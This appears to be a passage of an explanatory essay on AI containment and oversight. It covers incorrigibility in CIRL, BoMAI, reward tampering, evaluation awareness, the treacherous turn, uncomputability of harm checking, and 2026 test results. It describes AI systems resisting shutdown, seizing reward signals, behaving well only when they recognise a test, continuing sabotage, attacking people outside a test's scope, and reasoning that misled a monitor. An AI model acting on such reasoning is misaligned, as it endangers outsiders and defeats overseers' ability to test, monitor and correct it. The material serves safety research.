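A robot that is wrongly confident is more dangerous. If its designers assign zero probability to the −8, the robot estimates that acting and waiting are both worth 10, and even the slightest chance of human error makes acting the better choice. Later evidence cannot correct this, because the robot updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

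Ryan Carey worked through a similar failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, and advises the machine. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function that turns the −50 into +54. The faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action's 1, so it ignores the person's advice.

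In one game out of twenty, the machine is faulty and the risky action is harmful. The person loses an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 from those games. She can gain at most 2 in the others, so she would be better off without the machine, whatever she tells it.

An off-switch helps only if the machine cannot override it. Otherwise the faulty machine ignores it, because it expects to gain by carrying on. With a switch that always works, the person asks for the safe action and shuts down any machine that starts on the risky one. This earns her 1 from each working machine, nothing from each faulty one, and 0.9 on average. But if the machine can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty one takes it and her losses return.

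Carey also considered rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes machines that are working properly shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would otherwise have received leaves it indifferent, so the smallest advantage can determine what it does. The machine accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids shutdown if it could use the switch's hardware for something else.

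Carey objects that people most need an off-switch when everything else has failed, including the machine's beliefs about what they want. The off-switch theorem applies only if those beliefs are sound. He argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Such a module is containment, whereas deference based on the machine's beliefs is a form of alignment and fails when those beliefs do.

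### Nothing to gain outside the room

A third approach is to give the system a goal that nothing outside its container can advance. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed such a system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Like the oracles of earlier proposals, it communicates only through text, but the design also covers how it learns.

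BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, with a human operator locked in beside it. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode is over. Gaining power outside would therefore come too late to increase that reward, even if BoMAI could work out exactly how to do it. It might still seek power inside the room, for example by influencing the operator, but the walls limit how much that can achieve.

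This argument describes BoMAI's real incentives, but BoMAI acts on a model of the world that it has to learn, and that model could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues give an example. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and BoMAI's model might treat the contents of the cell as the reward, rather than what the operator typed. BoMAI would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changed the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

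Their solution is to make BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory while an episode is running. An explanation that uses *ℓ* cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, an explanation that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. Predicting the room and the outside world together should take more memory than predicting the room alone, so BoMAI should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends.

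Cohen and colleagues proved two main results about BoMAI's behavior in the limit of many episodes. BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over its choices for some episodes, and the mentor has to step in less and less often. BoMAI also eventually plans only with explanations in which its rewards do not depend on outside events it causes during the episode. The probability of the second result approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe.

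The proofs rest on strong assumptions. A true account of the world must be among the explanations that BoMAI considers, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world many times over, which no computer could do. Accurate explanations that give BoMAI a reason to interfere outside must need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues found some loose support for this in a public ranking of game-playing programs, where the better ones used more memory in larger environments. The proofs also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues argue only informally about the period before the limit, saying that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans.

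Training for current models resembles BoMAI in that developers usually score one attempt at a task at a time. But an attempt may involve tools, shared software and other AI systems, and no sealed door keeps their effects from reaching the score before the attempt ends. Current models also don't use the memory penalty. The largest difference is that BoMAI is built to pick whichever actions it expects to earn the most reward in the episode, whereas developers who train a neural network choose the reward but cannot directly see what the finished network is trying to achieve.

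Even a perfect BoMAI would try to convince its operator, whether or not it was right. Cohen and colleagues thought this problem was safe enough to fix by trial and error. They were more concerned that it might threaten to cause harm outside the box unless the operator gave it high rewards, but he could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he left.

### Taking the fish

BoMAI's short horizon is meant to prevent what happens in Bengio's story, where a bear takes the fish from its trainer's hands. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether sufficiently intelligent agents inevitably find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Cohen and colleagues regard seizing control of the signal as the correct action for a system that actually maximises long-run reward.

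Suppose that such a system receives 0.7 units of reward a day for doing its job. It could instead spend ten days preparing to seize the reward signal, receiving nothing during that time, and then receive 1 unit a day. Over 20 days, the job yields 14 units and seizure yields 10. Over 1,000 days, the job yields 700 and seizure yields 990. If seizure is certain to succeed, it yields more reward for a system that looks more than about 33 days ahead.

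An attempt to get past the limits may well fail. If failure means that people switch the system off and it earns nothing more, an even chance of success over 1,000 days makes the attempt worth 495, so the system sticks to its job. At a 90% chance, the attempt is worth 891, and the system has more reason to try. Similarly, a bear cub can have the same goal as an adult bear but behave because it would lose a fight. Stronger containment helps by lowering the chance of success, but it has to keep improving as the system does.

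In 2022 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, with Michael Osborne of Oxford, published a fuller version of the argument. Cohen explains it in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI system as its reward. The box is always right, which removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want.

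Suppose a box displays a number, and a camera reads it to set a system's reward. The system still has to work out where its reward comes from, and its experience fits two theories equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The system could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, and the reward would match the card. A system that maximises reward would then have reason to keep the card there and prevent anyone from removing it. More energy and better defences could always make the card a little safer. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports three researchers' conclusion that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

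### Whether trained systems want reward

The argument concerns a system that pursues reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner replied that training with reward does not necessarily produce one. Textbooks define reinforcement learning as an agent learning to maximise a reward signal, but in the policy-gradient methods Turner had in mind, the training procedure uses reward to change the network, strengthening whatever in it led to the rewarded behaviour.

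In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendency to notice litter, pick it up and find a bin. Suppose the robot later understands that the button changes it. Its training has not strengthened any wish for button presses, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It might even avoid pressing the button, because if it came to care about presses, it would stop collecting litter.

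A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it must favour systems that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for having descendants, yet produced people who want friends, food and sex, and who use contraception. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot had done all its tidying in a blue room, its training would have favoured a love of blue walls just as much.

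Some theorems, such as the one for Q-learning, guarantee that reinforcement learning ends with the policy that earns the most reward, but they require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner observed that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee does not apply there. The same observation weakens the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because that proof relies on the same exploration.

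Turner's reply doesn't rule out other motives for seizing the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. For the trainer, losing the button would be much the same problem under either motive. The warehouse result also holds whether or not the robot wants reward, because policy-gradient training would make trips outdoors rarer by strengthening the habit of staying in more than the habit of going out.

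Evidence from language models so far fits Turner's view better than the bear story. Models often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, but they seldom interfere with the reward itself. When Anthropic researchers trained Claude on a series of tasks that led step by step towards editing its own reward function, it edited the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. But the calculation about seizure predicts restraint from a weak reward-seeker too, so the result is better evidence about what models do now than about their goals.

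*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to an AI system whatever its goal, which would give nearly any capable system some reason to avoid being overridden. But training can select for systems that accept override anyway, and the paper concedes that its conjecture holds only where this selection fails to generalise to situations unlike those in training.

Turner acknowledged in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might favour reward-seeking. A robot that only collects litter can succeed by pursuing litter, but if a system is trained on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, reward may be the only thing they have in common. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the litter robot would have had to discover the idea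 on its own.

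## Does good behaviour under containment predict behaviour outside it?

Developers judge a trained network mostly by its behaviour, and a container lets them test it safely. But they usually test it because they hope to release it, so good behaviour in the container helps them only if it continues outside.

### What a test can show

Good test runs can't rule out misbehaviour, however many there are, although a single bad run is enough to show that a model can misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves at random on one task in a thousand. Its chance of getting through 300 test tasks without misbehaving is 0.999^300, or about 74%. After release, it would misbehave about a thousand times in its first million tasks. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent tests without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 tests.

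That much doubt remains even if the tests are a fair sample of the model's future work, and they seldom are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before and after release, considers it much harder to find out whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance than to find out what it can do. Similarly, a driving examiner can check that a candidate knows how to park, but not whether she will later drive drunk.

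### When the conditions change

A self-driving car trained only on dry roads may skid the first time it drives on ice. This is an ordinary failure to generalise. The car did not plan to skid, and its earlier good driving was genuine. The usual remedy is to test in more kinds of weather.

With language models it is harder to guess which differences matter. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software developer who had nothing to do with the hacking test AISI had set it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary the model had made of its work just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the target.

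With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A developer who had tested this model only by asking it questions would have found the answers reassuring. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to check this.

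Results can also depend on the point at which a test begins. None of the models UK AISI tested sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. But in tests of whether they would continue sabotage that had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, actively did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The tests for unprompted sabotage alone would not have shown this difference.

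### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an extreme case he called the treacherous turn. A system has goals that its makers would reject, and it works out that they will release it only if it behaves well. It therefore cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is too strong to stop. A friendly system would cooperate in the container too, so its makers cannot tell the two apart by watching them.

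Bostrom imagined years of encouraging experience before AI systems turn against people. Each generation of smarter machines has fewer accidents than the last, so people reasonably conclude that smarter machines are safer. Accidents really do decline, but the record comes from systems too weak to gain anything by rebelling.

Unlike the car on ice, the treacherous system behaves according to its estimate of its chances of success. The car skids whether or not anyone is watching, so more varied tests would probably expose its weakness. A more capable driving system would also probably skid less. Varied tests do little against a system that passes every test it recognises, and more capability makes it better at recognising them. Its failure would also come when its makers were least able to respond, whereas the car can fail whenever the road freezes.

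A system's good behaviour can fail to predict what it will do later, even if it hides nothing. Bostrom considered a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the system is fairly simple, the best it can do is to be helpful. Once it is clever enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The treacherous turn requires this ability, or at least an accurate sense of when rebellion would succeed, but the ability can distort test results even when a model plans no betrayal. Training could give a model a habit of taking extra care whenever a task looks artificial, much as many drivers habitually slow down for speed cameras.

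### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is dangerous after it has passed a test:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

Suppose that before the test, a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that safe systems always pass. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If dangerous systems pass 5% of the time, five of them pass along with the 900 safe ones, so the chance that a system that passed is dangerous falls to 5 in 905, or about 0.55%. If dangerous systems pass 90% of the time, 90 of them pass and the chance falls only to 90 in 990, or about 9%, even though the developers see the same clean result.

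Repeating the test helps only if a dangerous system might fail the next one. Suppose such a system either recognises all the tests and passes them, or recognises none and has a 5% chance of passing each.

| Chance that a dangerous system recognises the tests | Chance of danger after one pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
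| 90% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

If a dangerous system has an even chance of recognising the tests, nine more passes add little evidence that a system is safe. The developers would learn more from one test that the system could not recognise.

A failure is far more informative. Safe systems always pass in this example, so one failure proves that the system is dangerous. Real tests are less clear, because a harmless model might attack a target that it correctly believes to be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take such failures seriously anyway, because models sometimes mistake real targets for simulated ones. Mythos 5 inferred that the developer it attacked was simulated, partly because there were signs that he used AI coding assistants, as many human programmers do. OpenAI has also found models treating their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic.

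### How often models recognise tests

During a retrieval task in 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that somebody might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Measurement began in earnest the following year. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Needham and others showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

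Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They also chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

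These scores are probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcripts, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Every model judged transcripts written by one Claude model to be the most like real use. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

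Researchers can also check whether a model writes about being tested while it works. In 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in some tests. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

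Researchers examine a model's internal activity to detect whether it recognises a test without saying so. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

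By November 2026 Anthropic was counting the transcripts in which this internal recognition seemed to affect a real choice. The share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether the effect in that 43% makes the test results slightly too favourable or nearly worthless.

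A system can learn from its container that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Chalmers had earlier warned that an intelligent system might learn about its makers from the design of its simulated world.

### Why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5

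On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's conduct. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

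AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and ran them several times. It counted how often a model tried to launch an attack on somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
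| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, so recognition rose as the attacks fell. AISI's explanation predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had improved the models' dispositions while their general ability to understand their situation was growing.

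The models' stated reasons give Anthropic some support. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. But a model that behaved well only because it was being examined would presumably give the same reasons. The stated reasons are more useful as a warning about GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack, but mostly because of obstacles. Its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes did deliver one.

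Other tests show less improvement. When AISI recreated the July incident and started models partway through the attack, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 frequently continued it. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never did. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a separate Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Mythos 5.1 looks better than Mythos 5 on all of these tests, but its 0.3% would be a poor estimate of how often it does harm elsewhere.

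Models do not always behave better when they recognise that their environment is artificial. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it still attacked outsiders in nearly a third of them. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI therefore has to distinguish a model's belief that its environment is fake from its belief that someone is evaluating it, since the two could have opposite effects on its behaviour.

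Anthropic could help settle the dispute by suppressing a newer model's internal signals that it recognises a test, then repeating the simulations. If attacks stayed rare, better training would more likely explain the improvement. If they became common, much of the improvement would have depended on the model recognising the test. Researchers have already changed the safety-related behaviour of several models by altering such signals.

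### Agents that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, made a more pessimistic argument in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), written with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that plan over long periods. Many goals give such an agent a reason to deceive people and escape their control if it sees a good opportunity. Testing whether the agent would take a real opportunity is dangerous, but if testers use a fake one, a sufficiently capable agent may notice and behave well. They conclude that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources for building them.

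AISI's experience in 2026 illustrates the dilemma. Its July test revealed a serious fault partly because the model had a live internet connection, but that connection also exposed real people to the fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time and no longer is. The simulations that followed were safe, but nobody can be sure how to interpret their good results.

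Even so, current models are not the agents that the argument describes. Mythos 5 repeatedly failed the safe simulations too, so those tests did provide evidence about its behaviour. The best model in Li and colleagues' study still confused some tests with real use, and an agent that cannot tell them apart has to weigh the risk of being caught. If it would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, misbehaving is worthwhile only when it thinks the opportunity is more likely to be real than fake. Testers who can keep it unsure would therefore restrain it outside containment as well. This restraint is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a patient agent could wait for an opportunity that no tester would dare to offer, such as control of a working power grid.

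### Evidence from outside the test

Gradual release avoids part of the dilemma by making the opportunities real but small. A developer might let a few dozen of its own staff use a model, then a few hundred customers, and widen access only when each stage has gone well. Before releasing Mythos Preview for wider use by its staff, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but developers should rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

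Releasing a system in stages protects well against ordinary failures, which tend to appear while few people are using it. It protects less well against a treacherous turn, because a system waiting for a large opportunity to misbehave will pass up the small ones. Good behaviour at one stage is evidence about the next only if the next stage does not offer the system something worth waiting for. A developer that has watched a model answer customers' letters for six months has learned little about how it would behave with control of the company's servers.

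Internal evidence is valuable because researchers could use it to find a treacherous system's hidden plan while the system was still cooperating. Present tools are better at detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, but this recognition is too common to be a sign of treachery. Detecting it mostly helps testers decide which good results to discount. Suppressing it can also mislead them, since a model with altered internal activity may behave differently from the one people will use. Outside researchers usually cannot do this work on the leading commercial models because it requires access to the parameters.

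Monitoring a model in use lets its developer respond to what it does, whatever the tests predicted. The monitor is often a second AI system that reads the model's actions and written reasoning and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning had made it look acceptable.

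A monitor that catches a fault only on its hundredth appearance may be good enough for ordinary failures, since the developer can repair the model and compensate anyone harmed. If the first attempt could cause irreversible harm, the monitor has to catch that attempt, and the developer must still be able to stop the system when it does.

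## Could containment hold a system more capable than its builders?

People or their monitors can stop a first escape attempt only if they recognise it, and a system more capable than its builders might try something none of them has thought of. Some researchers conclude that nothing could contain such a system for long. Most of them reason informally about what it would be like to guard a much better thinker, but one group has offered a mathematical proof.

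### A checker that cannot exist

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether anyone could write a perfect harm checker, a program that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running a program *R* on an input *D* would harm people. They call this the harming problem. For a superintelligence, *D* would be the state of the world. A second program would block *R* if the checker's answer was yes and run it if the answer was no.

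Such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program and input. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a library catalogue meant to predict whether each book will have a sequel. One author promises to look up the entry for their own book and do the opposite, so the catalogue is wrong about that book whatever the entry is.

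For any program *T* and any input *I*, we can write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore use it to find out whether any program halts on any input. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

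A perfect harm checker would have to be able to solve very hard mathematical problems. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and do harm only if it found an exception. To decide whether that program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system must be able to simulate any other program, and that at least one of the actions open to it is harmful. Checking it is then as hard as checking every program. They add that people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. Superintelligence is a property of what a program does, and one that some programs would have and others would lack. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows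 that no general method can decide whether a program has a property of this kind.

### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if people can block its harmful actions and still allow the others. Their theorem is therefore about sorting the actions of a system that people want to use, which gives it much the same scope as Chalmers's argument against leakproof simulations. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not show that isolation fails. A sealed computer that affects nobody does not meet the paper's definition, although most people would call it contained. HaltHarm's first step is harmless only if *T* runs in isolation, so the proof itself relies on isolation working.

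It also concerns arbitrary programs, which nobody needs to run. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Engineers have also proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, work as intended. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

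Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard problem fits this reply fairly well. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no method can identify it for every size. When their paper came out, mathematicians knew the answer only for programs with up to four internal states, and about 40 five-state programs remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. But the problem gets harder very quickly as programs grow. The six-state record-holder that the paper mentions runs for more than 10^36,534 steps.

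Builders can also use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the programs it labels safe. Turing's theorem allows such a checker to be right every time it answers "safe", as long as it rejects some harmless programs. A checker that rejected every program would also meet this standard, so the difficulty is finding one that approves useful systems.

A limit on running time removes the halting problem. If *T* has to stop after a billion steps, the checker can run it in isolation for a billion steps and see whether it finishes. Melo and colleagues build on this idea. They accept that no program can verify an arbitrary AI model, and argue that developers should instead assemble models from parts and operations that they have already proved sound. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so a single pass always finishes. A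 developer could then in principle test every possible input, but there are 2^700 possible prompts of 100 seven-bit characters, or about 5 × 10^210, far more than the atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a second program, the judge, check each output when it appears and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless one. This avoids having to predict what the model will do, but the judge still has to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, also covers agents. An agent runs a model in a loop, which removes the guarantee that it will finish, so they propose a counter that forces it into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The counter makes alignment possible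 to check but, as they acknowledge, does not make the system aligned, since a harmful program can also halt within the limit.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, but write that in the best case people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A draft from five years earlier, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), did not include this concession. Its abstract called containment impossible, while the published abstract refers to "total containment". The Max Planck Society's press announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, has the stronger claim in its title.

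A checker with an arbitrarily small average error rate across many programs may still fail on a program chosen to defeat it. A system able to study the checker might choose such a program itself, which supports Babcock and colleagues' rule against letting a system study its checker.

Researchers still disagree about whether a very powerful system could be verifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not. Formal verification has worked for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they expect a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change to be too general for it. CSER replies that a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, and that engineers could design it not to run them. Current agents lend some support to Alfonseca and colleagues, because people use them largely to write and run new programs.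 A developer could limit how long those programs run and block any that its tools could not verify, but this would make the agent less useful.

### Guarding a faster thinker

Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, thinks the burden of proof lies on people who believe that control is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he objected that nobody had shown the problem to be solvable even in principle. He described walls, off-switches and similar limits on capability as temporary measures at best. He also wanted perfect safety, because one failure might leave no chance to try again. By that standard, even Alfonseca and colleagues' tiny error rate is too high. But no engineer could meet that standard for a bridge either, so failing to meet it does not by itself show that containment is not worth trying.

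Yampolskiy quotes a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. People call something impossible when they have a mathematical proof from stated axioms, but also when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". The informal case against containing a superintelligence is of the second sort. Builders can block only the routes they foresee. A stronger optimiser searches a wider range of actions, including some they did not foresee, and needs only one open route to escape.

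The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a version of this argument at a NASA symposium, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only a little data passing in and out. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

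At that ratio, the prisoner has nearly two years to think for every minute that the masters spend reading a message, and more than 2,700 years for every day. But Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough for every mind, since a dog's mind might run for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. The same doubt applies to his prisoner, who has plenty of time but very little information. After a few centuries with the same books and the same view of the street, further thought may add little, so the limit on data protects the masters even though they think far more slowly.

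Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes an argument in *Control Inversion* (2025) that requires a much smaller difference in speed. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of the company. If the executive took what felt like a weekend off, the staff would have 100 days to make decisions. The executive still has the title and the power to dismiss people, but learns of most decisions long after later decisions depend on them. Wiener's worry in 1960 was similar, but in Aguirre's example the company also expands while the executive is catching up.

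Aguirre defines meaningful control as five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, keep its behaviour within bounds, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people would lose all five over a superintelligence, because a hostile one would outmanoeuvre them and even a well-meaning one would work too fast and in too much depth for their approval to mean much. The second argument is more original. It applies even if the system does not want to escape, and stronger containment would not answer it, because people would still be accepting advice that they could not evaluate. But it is an argument against using the system's output at that speed. Keepers who could tolerate falling behind might accept only as much advice as they could check.

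Aguirre does not consider control mathematically impossible. He allows that it might be achieved with formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable only gradually. CSER and Melo and colleagues recommend a similar approach, though he thinks it would require the industry to reverse nearly all of its current priorities.

### The next lane over

Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an AI system, after somebody adds a restriction, tends to choose whatever is closest to the banned strategy. Suppose that a satnav keeps sending lorries down a village lane, so the council closes the lane to lorries. The satnav then sends them down the next lane, because it is still searching for the quickest route and the closure has removed only one option. If the council closes that lane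 too, there may be another.

The problem arises when a system searches for ways to achieve a result, the range of possible actions is too large to list, and the system's objective leaves out the reason for the restriction. It does not arise in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can completely forbid the centre square because there are only nine squares and none of the others is almost the centre. A satnav that counted disturbance to villagers against a route would avoid the second lane without a new sign.

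Allowing a system only approved actions is safer than banning dangerous ones, because its designers don't have to foresee every danger. Container designers do this when they give an agent three approved tools and block all others. The system may still find an unexpected use for an approved tool, but its operators know which tools to monitor.

Yudkowsky argues that designers should never build an AI system that comes into conflict with its operators, which he calls the non-adversarial principle. For example, they should first try to build a system that would do nothing harmful on the internet, and disconnect it only as a precaution. He compares this with the containment building of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build in case the core melts, though no sensible plan includes a meltdown. If a system did start looking for a way out, he would treat that as evidence that its design had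 already failed, even if it didn't find one.

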